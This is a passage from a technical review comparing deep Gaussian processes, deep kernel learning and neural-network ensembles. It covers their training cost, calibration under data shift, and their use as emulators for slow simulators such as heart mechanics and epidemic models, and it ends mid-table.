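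The deep GPs in the accuracy tests had wider layers than the one timed at 0.069 seconds per step. On the taxi data, each of the four inner layers had nine outputs, bringing the total to 37, compared with five in the timed model. The 500,000 training steps would take 9.6 hours at the timed model's speed, or about three days if the time grew in proportion to the number of outputs. The true figure is probably less than three days, because a graphics card computes many outputs in parallel.

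The inference method can affect training time more than the number of layers does. Xu and colleagues report the following times per training step for four-layer models. The last column is the CIFAR-10 time multiplied by the 20,000 steps they used.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 features | CIFAR-10 features, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSVI | 0.54 s | 0.66 s | 3.7 hours |
| Implicit posterior | 0.62 s | 0.78 s | 4.3 hours |
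| Hamiltonian sampling | 1.22 s | 8.61 s | 47.8 hours |
| Diffusion, fixed start | 0.50 s | 0.69 s | 3.8 hours |
| Diffusion bridge | 0.55 s | 0.74 s | 4.1 hours |

The diffusion bridge, the most accurate method tested, took only 12% longer than DSVI on CIFAR-10. Hamiltonian sampling took 13 times as long as DSVI there, but only about twice as long on the digits. *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) replaces separate layers with a continuous transformation, and one version of its model took 5 to 14 times as long to train as another on the same data.

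Deep GPs that sample the hidden values directly can be slow even on small data sets. *Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* (2026) reports average times of 280 seconds on a diabetes data set and 1,182 seconds on a data set of vehicle silhouettes, each with fewer than a thousand examples. The Vecchia approximation reduced these times to 127 and 799 seconds, with some loss of accuracy. A random forest, a neural network and a GP with inducing points were all substantially faster.

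Adding derivative measurements makes sampling even slower. With n simulation runs and D inputs, each run supplies 1 + D numbers, so computation scales as (n + nD)³ instead of n³, a thousandfold increase for nine inputs. However, *Gradient-enhancement and Gradient Predictions for Deep Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) notes that when the simulator is slow, running it is the greatest computational burden. If each simulation takes a day, 20 minutes of model fitting adds little to the total time.

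### SIKA-GP and the cost of inducing points

*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) reduces the dependence on the number of inducing points, M, from M² to log M. It gives each feature its own one-dimensional GP and adds the results. Each GP uses the Laplace kernel exp(−θ|x − x′|), where θ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Its M = 2^L + 1 inducing points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1.

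On this grid, the GP is equivalent to a weighted sum of M fixed functions. Two cover the whole interval. The rest are bumps in L levels: one bump of width 1, then two of width ½, four of width ¼, and so on. An input such as 0.3 lies under only one bump at each level, so only L + 2 functions contribute to the GP's value there. That is 9 functions with 129 inducing points and 12 with 1,025.

In a deep GP with two hidden layers, this reduced the time per epoch from 19.4 to 2.8 seconds on a data set of gas measurements, from 33.3 to 15.8 on Kin40K and from 56.5 to 28.9 on Protein. Any changes in prediction error were within the spread between runs. For DKL, Zhao and colleagues compared SIKA-GP with SVDKL and with DAK, a similar additive model that evaluates all M functions. The table shows training time in seconds per epoch.

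| Task | SVDKL | DAK | SIKA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 from scratch | poor convergence | 102.6 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 20.1 |
| Chatbot requests, DistilBERT | 561 | 373 | 205 |

The ResNet-34 without a GP took 8.8 seconds per epoch. Even the fastest GP version more than doubled that time, and SVDKL took almost five times as long. DUE's overhead was much smaller, at 4%. DUE has ten inducing points in total, whereas the ResNet-34 GP models have 129 for each of 512 features and draw 20 samples per example.

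So many inducing points may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10, SIKA-GP was 94.6% accurate with 5 inducing points per feature and 94.8% accurate with either 129 or 1,025. An image classifier that works with so few gains little from a method that makes a thousand practical. SIKA-GP also restricts the choice of kernel. On CIFAR-100, DAK with a squared-exponential kernel was the most accurate, at 77.4% compared with 76.6% for SIKA-GP, though it took 37.4 seconds per epoch instead of 20.1. The savings are more valuable for deep GPs on tabular data, where no large network takes up most of the computation.

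### Comparing times across papers

Timings are a good guide to how the models compare only when they come from the same paper and the same machine. On CIFAR-10, SVDKL took about three and a half minutes per epoch in van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests and 47 seconds in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a different network. Salimbeni and Deisenroth's five-layer model ran 13 times as fast on a graphics card as on an ordinary processor. In *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling*, the conjugate gradient solver ran on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, while the exact and inducing-point GPs ran on a single processor core.

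Training times may not be comparable even within one paper. In Stephenson's tests on the bicycle data, a network with 128 units per hidden layer took 28 seconds to train and one with 512 units took 7. A smaller network shouldn't be slower, so the runs probably differed in settings or in hardware, since Stephenson used two kinds of graphics card.

### The cost of a prediction

After training, a GP with M inducing points takes about M operations to compute the mean at a new input and M² to compute the variance. A deep GP repeats this calculation for every random path through its layers. With 100 paths, the example deep GP, with layers of 10, 10 and 1 outputs, takes about 2 × 10⁷ operations per prediction, roughly 70 times as many as the small network with a GP on top. Using fewer paths takes less computation but makes the predicted distribution noisier.

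DKL classifiers also draw samples, but only from the final GP, so DUE's 32 draws take very little time. The draws take a noticeable amount of time when there are more inducing points. On the CIFAR-100 test images, the plain ResNet-34 took 2.0 seconds, while the pretrained models took 7.1 seconds with SIKA-GP and 13.4 with SVDKL.

Stephenson's model predicted faster than the GP with inducing points on seven of the eight regression data sets. On the bicycle data, for example, it took 7 microseconds per point, compared with 60 for the GP. It was slower on the largest data set, at 529 microseconds compared with 203, probably because the timing includes a pass over all 2 million training points. The test averages the time for that pass over only 1,000 predictions, but in regular use the pass would happen once.

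### Costs that the timings leave out

The times per epoch for pretrained DKL models exclude pretraining and failed runs, which are common enough to matter. SVDKL converged poorly on CIFAR-100 without pretraining, and Ober and colleagues' DKL models sometimes stayed at chance accuracy when trained from scratch.

Tuning can take longer than training or running the model. GPDNN, the DKL model that DUE builds on, uses one optimiser for pretraining and another for joint training, with separate learning rates for the network and the GP. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found such models more cumbersome than an ensemble. DUE reuses the plain network's settings, but someone still has to choose the limit for spectral normalisation. A full run takes about six hours, so trying four values takes about a day.

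Joint training also takes more programming. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) comes with a notebook that trains the network and then fits a standard GP to its features, leaving joint training as an extension. For deep GPs, *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* notes that the kernel matrices of inner layers can become ill-conditioned, so that small rounding errors cause large errors in the result. This happens when an earlier layer maps different points to almost the same place, which makes their rows in the next kernel matrix nearly identical.

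### Stored features and ensembles

A frozen-feature GP avoids most of this computation if a trained network already exists. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, computing all the features takes one pass without gradients, which should be much faster than a training epoch (1 minute 43 seconds). Storing 640 features for each of the 50,000 images takes 128 MB in single precision. A GP with 100 inducing points and ten outputs needs about 5 × 10⁹ operations per pass over these features, plus a similar number for the kernel values, so the user can try many kernels in the time DUE needs for a few epochs. Training on randomly altered images is less convenient because the user has to store features for every altered copy.

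An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one, both to train and to run. If one Wide ResNet is already trained, training the other four would take about 23 more hours on the same graphics card, or about six hours on four cards. The extra networks need no new code or tuning, which is an advantage over DKL.

Full ensembles are impractical for very large models, but some variants use fewer resources. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, 2026) splits each weight matrix into fixed directions and their strengths, and trains separate strengths for each ensemble member. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. It saves memory more than running time, because each member still needs a separate pass through the layers where its weights differ.

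The members of a shallow ensemble share every layer except the last, so the ensemble needs only one pass through the network, as does a GP on network features. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tests shallow ensembles on models that predict the energies and forces in molecules. For the network design that needed more compute, starting from a pretrained model saved over 80% of the training time on three data sets. For the design that needed less, it saved no time on the data set with the smallest molecules.

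## Calibration when the data shift

A single GP model could replace an ensemble if its error bars were equally good. Error bars are hardest to get right, and most needed, on data unlike the training set. A drastic difference, such as a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles, requires different things of a model than a mild one, such as a blurred photograph of a cat.

### Spotting foreign inputs and staying calibrated

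None of the classes fits the house number, so the only useful response is high uncertainty. AUROC measures how well a model does this. The blurred cat still has a correct label, so the model should give an answer, and its confidence should match its accuracy on such images.

A model can distinguish foreign images from clean ones well but be badly calibrated on blurred ones. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident on clean images, 90% on blurred ones and 80% on foreign ones. Its confidence separates foreign from clean images perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But if it is right on only 60% of the blurred images, its ECE on them is 0.30. The AUROC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

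A model can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be badly calibrated on familiar ones, as Liu and colleagues found in 2022 when they compared SNGP with other models. One of them, IsoMax+, classifies an image by the distance from its features to a learned prototype of each class. After training on CIFAR-10, it detected images of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.946 for a plain network. But its expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary test images was 0.525, because it was right 95.6% of the time with an average confidence of only about 43%.

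The two tasks can conflict. Liu and colleagues prove that if foreign inputs could have any labels, the safest prediction for them gives every class the same probability. For inputs that may or may not be familiar, the best prediction is a weighted average of this and the model's usual probabilities. If the model treated blurred images as entirely foreign, this rule would make its predictions far too cautious. With ten classes, its confidence would be about 10% on images it could still classify with 60% accuracy, which gives an ECE of about 0.50.

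### Where a shifted input ends up

In a GP on network features, blurring an input or adding noise to it changes the error bar only by moving the input's features. Suppose the training data consist of one measurement of 1 at feature value 0 and one of −1 at feature value 4. The lengthscale and signal variance are both 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. A new input resembles the first training input and would also give a measurement of 1, but it has been blurred or made noisy. The table shows the prediction for three possible values of its feature.

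| Feature of the altered input | Mean | Variance of a new measurement | Distance from the mean to 1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.91 | 0.19 | 4.4 |

If the alteration doesn't change the feature, the prediction remains correct. If the feature moves into the gap between the training points, the prediction is useless, but the error bar is wide enough to reflect that. If the feature moves onto the other training point, the GP makes a wrong prediction with a narrow error bar. A distance-preserving network should make this last case less likely.

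Even in the gap, the width of the error bar depends on a lengthscale fitted to clean data, which contain no information about how quickly accuracy falls as images get blurrier. A GP will usually become less confident on altered inputs, but its confidence may therefore fall too much or too little.

In a deep GP, the outcome also depends on the mean function of the first layer. The next table extends the earlier example of a single measurement of 1 at x = 0 with a more distant input at x = 10 and a first layer whose mean equals its input. Every layer has signal variance 1 and lengthscale 1.

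| Model | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 | Mean at x = 10 | Variance at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GP on x | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GP on a feature that merges all three inputs | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Two-layer deep GP, zero mean | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Two-layer deep GP, identity mean | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the first layer has a zero mean, the error bar stops widening at about x = 3 and would be the same at x = 1,000. This layer draws the hidden value of every distant input from the same standard Gaussian, so some draws always land close to the training point's hidden value. If the first layer instead has the identity as its mean, it maps x = 10 to a hidden value near 10, where the second layer has no data, so the variance returns to its prior value.

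These figures assume exact inference. Deep GPs are usually fitted with DSVI, and Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues showed that the inner layers are then often almost deterministic near the training data. A mildly altered input gets practically a single hidden value, and the second layer can be confidently wrong in the same way as a GP on network features. The extra uncertainty of a deep GP therefore appears mostly far from the data, so it helps more with foreign inputs than with blurred ones.

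### SNGP on corrupted images

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on standard sets of test images corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. They used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the ECE on clean and corrupted images.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
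|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.032 | 0.103 |
| GP layer only | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.050 |

SNGP's improvement in calibration over the plain network is largest on CIFAR-100. Both models classified about 55% of the corrupted images there correctly. If they were overconfident throughout, the plain network's average confidence was about 81% and SNGP's about 61%. A single SNGP was much better calibrated on CIFAR-100 than an ensemble of ten plain networks, and about as well calibrated as the ensemble on the other two data sets. The ensemble was more accurate on corrupted images. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 44.9%, compared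 with 41.1% for SNGP.

Corruption still worsened SNGP's calibration, raising its ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.017 to 0.099. The GP layer without spectral normalisation was just as well calibrated on the corrupted images. Spectral normalisation did help on chatbot requests, where the ECE was measured on a mixture of valid and out-of-scope requests. SNGP had an ECE of 0.014 on this mixture, compared with 0.024 for the plain network and 0.075 for the GP layer alone.

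SNGP greatly improved calibration on CIFAR-100, but it was only very slightly better than the plain network at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

Combining SNGP with other methods sometimes improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones. An ensemble of SNGPs had less than half the ECE of a single SNGP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but three times the ECE on clean ImageNet images. The increase is probably because averaging tends to lower confidence while raising accuracy, which makes well-calibrated models underconfident. The same may have happened when Liu and colleagues added dropout, which averages over random versions of a network, to the GP layer. Dropout reduced the ECE from 0.100 to 0.048 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but raised it from 0.034 to 0.126 on clean CIFAR-100 images.

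The augmentation method AugMix had a larger effect than the GP layer. It reduced the plain network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.153 to 0.035, and SNGP's from 0.099 to 0.026. It also raised the plain network's accuracy on those images from 79.0% to 87.5%. A user who can imitate the expected corruption during training should probably do that before adding a GP layer.

A low ECE under corruption can also be partly luck, because a model that is underconfident on clean images becomes better calibrated as its accuracy falls towards its confidence. In an extreme example, IsoMax+'s ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.525 on clean images to 0.439 on corrupted ones. SNGP's results are more convincing because its ECE was also low on clean images.

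### Later tests of SNGP

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels et al., 2022) is more critical of methods that, like SNGP and DUE, estimate uncertainty from a single network. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that such methods can be competitive at detecting foreign inputs but poorly calibrated under distribution shift. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above. SNGP was much better calibrated than a plain network on corrupted images, but an ECE of 0.099 is still poor for someone who needs reliable probabilities.

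The most recent large comparison, from November 2026, is less favourable to SNGP even on detection. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for uncertainty estimation and uses it to test 23 methods on images. One task is selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer on the inputs it is most uncertain about. The score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged as the share declined rises from 0 towards 100%. For detection, the "near" foreign images resemble the training classes more than the "far" ones do. The table shows averages over repeated runs.

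| Model | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near AUROC | ImageNet, far AUROC | CIFAR-10, selective prediction | CIFAR-10, near AUROC | CIFAR-10, far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |

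SNGP scored below the plain network in every column. The ImageNet models started from pretrained weights and were trained for only 20 more epochs, which may have been too few to adapt to spectral normalisation. That can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, because those networks were trained from scratch.

But the implementation or its settings may also be at fault. In another of their tests, the model repeatedly chose which examples to have labelled next. On a data set of letters, SNGP's accuracy averaged 0.286 over the rounds, while a plain network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.934. Poor choices can't explain the gap, because every model started with 1,000 random examples. SNGP seems to have hardly learned the task. So the benchmark is good evidence that SNGP can be difficult to use, but weaker evidence of how well it performs when trained properly. The image scores above also don't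 measure calibration on corrupted images, and the 23 methods include neither ordinary DKL nor a deep GP.

### Comparing error bars with the true uncertainty

Most tests can't show whether an epistemic error bar is correct, because nobody knows how uncertain the model ought to be. Wizgall and colleagues avoided this problem in August 2026 by keeping the inputs of 13 real tabular data sets and generating new targets. They drew each target function from a known prior (a GP, a sum of decision trees or a small Bayesian neural network) and added noise of known size. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible given that prior and the training sample.

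One study defines a model's true epistemic uncertainty at each new input as the variance of the plausible functions plus the squared difference between their mean and the model's prediction. If the plausible functions have mean 2 and variance 0.3 at some input and the model predicts 3, the true value is 0.3 + 1² = 1.3. A model that reports 0.3 gets the variance right but leaves out the error in its prediction. Most of the methods had this weakness, with estimates that followed the variance more closely than the full quantity.

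The score was the rank correlation between the estimated and the true uncertainty, averaged over 312 kinds of task with ten repetitions each. SNGP scored 0.65 and DKL 0.38, while the scores of all the methods ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The top three were SNGP and two GPs without a neural network, one an exact GP and the other a GP with inducing points that uses a second GP to model how the noise varies. The same three came top whether the target functions came from a GP, trees or a neural network. The data sets had at most 4,771 training points and 21 inputs, which suits an ordinary GP.

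Half of the tasks had no training data in the outermost fifth of the inputs, so the models had to extrapolate there. The methods ranked almost the same in these tasks as in the others, so DKL's poor result is not specific to shifted data.

Spectral normalisation probably explains only part of the gap between SNGP and DKL. Wizgall and colleagues added it to several other neural network methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 or 0.11 for four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but made no difference for ensembles or dropout. For the same four methods, stronger weight decay raised the correlation by at most half as much. If spectral normalisation had a similar effect on DKL, about 0.16 of the 0.27 gap would remain. The training method is another possible cause, because this version of DKL maximised the exact marginal likelihood on the full training set, as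 in the experiments where Ober and colleagues found severe overfitting.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained each method on white wines and tested whether its epistemic uncertainty could be used to detect red ones. The second column of figures covers only a subset of red and white wines at similar distances from the training data.

| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, wines at matched distances |
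|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| DKL | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Distance to the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |

On all wines, a simple distance measure did as well as any method, and DKL's features had evidently lost some of the distance information. When distance no longer helped, the exact GP and SNGP were barely better than chance. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, and a classifier trained on both colours could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.954. The ensemble did best because its networks' predictions differed more on these combinations. Preserving distance therefore helps with one kind of shift, and a method that detects that kind well may not detect others.

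This work shows that SNGP orders inputs by uncertainty much better than DKL does. It can't show whether SNGP's 90% intervals contain 90% of the values, because rank correlation and AUROC don't measure the width of the error bars.

### Deep GPs on corrupted tables

Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) provide the most direct evidence for deep GPs in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*. They compared a deep GP fitted with DSVI, a deep sigma point process and an ensemble of neural networks on two tabular data sets. The first has 45,730 protein structures with nine features each, and the task is to predict a distance between 0 and 21 ångströms. The second has 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 values each, and the task is to recognise epileptic seizures.

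For regression, calibration was measured by how often the true value fell inside the model's interval at each confidence level. If the 90% intervals contain only 70% of the values, the error at that level is 0.20. The ECE is the average error over all levels. The results on unshifted test data were as follows.

| Model | Protein, ECE | Protein, mean absolute error | Seizures, ECE | Seizures, accuracy |
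|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 0.132 | 3.43 | 0.054 | 91.2% |
| Sigma points | 0.026 | 4.02 | 0.035 | 96.9% |
| Ensemble | 0.112 | 5.53 | 0.040 | 97.6% |

On the protein data, the deep GP had the most accurate predictions but was overconfident at almost every level. The tuning may have contributed to the overconfidence. On both data sets, the search selected a learning rate of 0.1 for the deep GP, the top of its range, so a higher rate may work better.

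They then altered the test data in five ways at increasing severity, without retraining. The table shows what each alteration does at the highest severity, 0.8. The last column gives the average squared distance from the centre of the data across the nine protein features, which is 9 before any alteration because each feature has variance 1.

| Alteration | Effect at severity 0.8 | Average squared distance from the centre |
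|---|---|---|
| Noise | adds random noise to every value | 14.8, for noise with standard deviation 0.8 |
| Masking | sets about 80% of values to zero | 1.8 |
| Scaling | multiplies every value by 1.8 | 29.2 |
| Permutation | replaces about 80% of values with those of other rows | 9.0 |
| Outliers | moves about 80% of values up or down by three standard deviations | 73.8 |

Outliers and scaling move inputs away from the training data, so a GP should become less certain. Masking sets features to zero, which is the average of every feature, so it moves inputs towards the centre. If there are training points near the centre, a GP may become more confident even though masking has removed most of the information.

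van der Lende and colleagues trained each model five times and pooled the results of all five alterations at each severity. On the protein data, the deep GP had the highest ECE and its calibration got worse fastest. Its prediction error also rose quickly, so it lost its lead to the sigma point model at high severities. The sigma point model's ECE rose more slowly and was the lowest at most severities. The ensemble's ECE stayed at about 0.11 throughout.

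The abstract describes the ensembles as more robust in both performance and calibration, but the conclusion recommends sigma points. The protein results support the conclusion. The ensemble was stable, but its prediction error was the highest at every severity. If the targets were spread evenly between 0 and 21, always predicting 10.5 would give a mean absolute error of 5.25, slightly better than the ensemble's 5.53. The ensemble's predictions therefore probably depended very little on the inputs, which would explain why they changed little when the inputs shifted. A properly trained ensemble would have been much harder to beat.

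The ensemble compared better on the seizure data, where it had the highest accuracy at every severity. All three models kept a low ECE. The sigma point model usually had the lowest median ECE, but its accuracy fell more steeply than the ensemble's and its ECE varied more between runs and alterations.

The sigma point model was the best calibrated under shift in this comparison, but its result on the protein data may not be evidence for depth. For those data, the appendix lists a hidden layer of three GPs for the deep GP but none for the sigma point model. For the seizure data, the deep GP had one hidden layer of five GPs and the sigma point model had two such layers. If the sigma point model had no hidden layer on the protein data, it was a single GP trained on the predictive objective, with no hidden values for the sigma points to represent. This is plausible because, in a separate experiment,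 extra layers tended to worsen the model's log likelihood on the protein data. Jankowiak and colleagues had also found that the predictive objective mattered more than a second layer.

None of these studies tests a deep GP and a GP on network features under the same shift. Van der Lende and colleagues suggest, as future work, putting a deep GP on top of a neural network for images. The studies test SNGP's calibration under shift on images and that of deep GPs on two tabular datasets, so the models' ECEs can't show which is more robust.

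### Recalibrating on clean data

A user with some spare labelled data can adjust a trained model's confidence. For a classifier, the simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number. Suppose a two-class model gives every clean image a score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, but is right only 90% of the time. Dividing the scores by 1.37 lowers its confidence to 90%. If blurring then reduces its accuracy to 70% without changing its scores, the recalibrated model is still overconfident by 20 percentage points, compared with 25 without recalibration.

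For regression, the equivalent is to multiply all the standard deviations by one number. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain only 75% of the values on clean data. If the errors are Gaussian, multiplying the standard deviations by 1.43 corrects this. If a shift then doubles the errors while the model's predicted standard deviations stay the same, the recalibrated intervals contain 59% of the values, compared with 43% without recalibration.

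Recalibration on clean data therefore corrects the overconfidence a model already had, but not the overconfidence that the shift adds. It does not help a model that is already well calibrated on clean data, because the best scaling factor is 1. This fits the results of Lehmann and colleagues on frozen image encoders under simulated cloud, where temperature scaling barely changed the ECE while a GP roughly halved it. Recalibration might help the deep GP on the protein data more, since that model was overconfident before any shift, but van der Lende and colleagues did not test this.

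Hofman and colleagues found that temperature scaling had mixed effects on other uses of uncertainty. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC for detecting far out-of-distribution images from 0.779 to 0.803 but lowered the selective prediction score from 0.927 to 0.914. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, scored below the uncorrected network on both measures (0.738 and 0.887). A more flexible correction fits the clean data more closely, but this is no advantage on data that differ from them.

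## Direct comparisons by kind of problem

Few studies run DKL and a deep GP on the same data. Most comparisons test only one of them against ordinary GPs or neural networks. *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* uses both as emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of a slow computer simulation.

### Heart mechanics

The simulation computes how the left ventricle stretches as it fills with blood. Its ten inputs are a stiffness and a rate of stiffening for each of five zones of the heart wall, and its 52 outputs are the final volume and 51 strains. The aim is to infer the stiffness of each zone from the strains in a patient's scan. This takes thousands of simulation runs at about 20 minutes each, whereas an emulator predicts the outputs in milliseconds.

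The researchers compressed the outputs to 21 numbers and trained eight emulators on 5,661 runs, which would take about 79 days to compute one after another. For each of 120 test runs, they searched for the inputs whose emulated outputs best matched the true ones. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered inputs. Since the inputs ranged from 0.1 to 5, always guessing the midpoint would give an error of about 2.0.

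| Emulator | Training runs | Outputs modelled | Squared error of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | most similar to the test case | separately | 2.064 |
| Exact GP | most similar to the test case | jointly | 0.085 |
| DKL | most similar to the test case | separately | 0.024 |
| DKL | most similar to the test case | jointly | 0.0096 |
| GP with inducing points | all | separately | 0.078 |
| GP with inducing points | all | jointly | 0.0080 |
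| Deep GP, two layers | all | jointly | 0.062 |
| Neural network | all | jointly | 0.012 |

Learned features clearly helped the local models. With joint outputs, DKL had about a ninth of the exact GP's error. But a GP without a network did slightly better than DKL when it could use all the runs, and the deep GP had almost eight times that GP's error. The outputs may vary smoothly enough for one layer to be sufficient. DKL and the deep GP had different training data, so their scores don't show which construction is better. The researchers did not report training times, but they used DKL only on small subsets to keep the joint training manageable, and they found deep GPs with more than two layers impractical and numerically unstable.

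The uncertainty test included only the three most accurate emulators, so the deep GP has no scores for it. For each test case, a sampler drew many sets of inputs that were consistent with that case. The table shows how often the resulting 95% intervals contained the true input and how much of the original variance remained.

| Emulator | Coverage of 95% intervals | Remaining share of the prior variance |
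|---|---|---|
| GP with inducing points, joint outputs | 96.3% | 0.3% to 3.5% |
| DKL, joint outputs | 96.6% | 62% to 93% |
| Neural network | 88.1% | 0.2% to 1.5% |

DKL's high coverage is not enough to show that its uncertainty estimates were good, because a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also cover the truth about 95% of the time. DKL's best guesses were accurate, so its predicted variances were probably much larger than its errors, which made many different inputs seem plausible. This is the opposite of the overconfidence that Ober and colleagues found. The network was overconfident, with coverage as low as 78.3% for one input, but it still scored slightly better than the GP on the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards narrow distributions close to the truth. The researchers chose the GP for the rest of their work.

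### Simulators whose smoothness changes

Deep GPs suit slow simulators. Users can often run such a simulator only a few hundred times, which gives too little data to train a large network but makes it practical to use methods that sample every hidden value. The inputs are usually a handful of physical quantities, and distances between inputs are already meaningful, so there is less need to learn a representation. A standard kernel is also more likely to get the smoothness wrong, because the output of many simulators changes abruptly when, for example, a flow becomes supersonic.

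*Generalized and Scalable Deep Gaussian Process Emulation* compares a deep GP with two single-layer GPs on a function that jumps from −1 to 1 halfway along its single input. All three models allow the noise to vary with the input. The training data were 20 to 100 noisy measurements at each of 100 evenly spaced inputs. The single-layer GPs' error bars widened between the training inputs even where the function was flat.

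The bulges appear because these GPs need a short lengthscale everywhere to fit the jump. Midway between two noiseless measurements, a squared-exponential GP with signal variance 1 has a variance of 0.002 if the measurements are half a lengthscale apart and 0.35 if they are two lengthscales apart. The deep GP avoided the bulges and predicted the mean much more accurately, but it took about 13 to 15 seconds to fit, compared with 0.3 seconds for the faster competing method. That method predicted the size of the noise more accurately with 20 or 40 measurements per input, and the deep GP was more accurate only with more than 40.

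The second test was an epidemic simulator with five inputs. One controls contact with the outside world, and new infections start to arrive from outside when it passes 0.5. With runs at 200 input settings, the deep GP scored about as well as the other two GPs did with 500. If each run were slow, needing fewer runs would matter far more than the extra fitting time.

In the third test, the models predicted the number of prey left in a simulated ecosystem from four inputs. The data came from runs at 300 settings. Many runs ended in extinction, so zeros were common. The table gives the average negative log likelihood on new runs; lower is better.

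| Model | Distribution of the counts | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Poisson | 10.50 | 0.03 s |
| Single-layer GP | Poisson | 6.79 | 43 s |
| Deep GP | Poisson | 5.78 | 85 s |
| Deep GP | Poisson with extra zeros | 3.45 | 151 s |
| Deep GP | negative binomial | 3.25 | 171 s |
| Deep GP | negative binomial with extra zeros | 3.18 | 236 s |

Adding a second layer improved the score by 1.0, and replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows more scatter, improved it by another 2.5. The single-layer GP was tested only with the Poisson distribution, so it is unclear how much the second layer would help if both models used the negative binomial.

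The same software also classified four small tables of 149 to 846 examples. On the largest, which describes vehicle silhouettes in four classes, the deep GP was right 80.1% of the time and a small neural network 79.3%. But the deep GP gave the correct class a typical (geometric mean) probability of 65%, while the network gave it 0.5%, much less than the 25% from guessing. The network evidently gave many wrong answers a probability close to 100%. A random forest gave the correct class a typical probability of 61%, much closer to the deep GP's, and took under a second. The study didn't test DKL, and the small network is not a substitute for it, because it has only one hidden layer and no GP.

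A third layer helped with the mean of the step function but gave similar or worse results elsewhere. On the vehicle data, it raised the fitting time from 20 to 86 minutes.

### Combining cheap and expensive simulations

Many simulators have a coarse version that runs quickly and a detailed one that runs slowly. A multi-fidelity emulator learns from many coarse runs and a few detailed ones. The classic model, from Kennedy and O'Hagan, assumes

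y_detailed(x) = ρ y_coarse(x) + δ(x),

where ρ is a constant and the correction δ is a GP. A deep GP can instead make each version a layer,

y_detailed(x) = f(x, y_coarse(x)),

where f is a GP. Suppose the detailed output is always the square of the coarse one. No constant ρ can then relate the two, so δ has to make up the difference at every x, whereas f can learn the square directly. But f is harder to learn from a few runs.

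*Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (Xiong, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a tsunami model and a plant growth model. It also tests hierarchical kriging, which uses the coarse emulator's prediction as the prior mean for the detailed one, and BayHEm, which passes on the covariance as well. The tsunami model has two inputs and three versions, which take 17 seconds, 30 seconds and two and a half hours per run. Xiong and colleagues ran them 60, 40 and 10 times. The plant model has 13 inputs, and they ran its coarse version 100 times and its detailed version 30 times.

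They left out one detailed run at a time and predicted it. The table gives the typical error as a share of the output range, with the coverage of the 95% intervals in brackets.

| Emulator | Tsunami, 10 detailed runs | Plant growth, 30 detailed runs |
|---|---|---|
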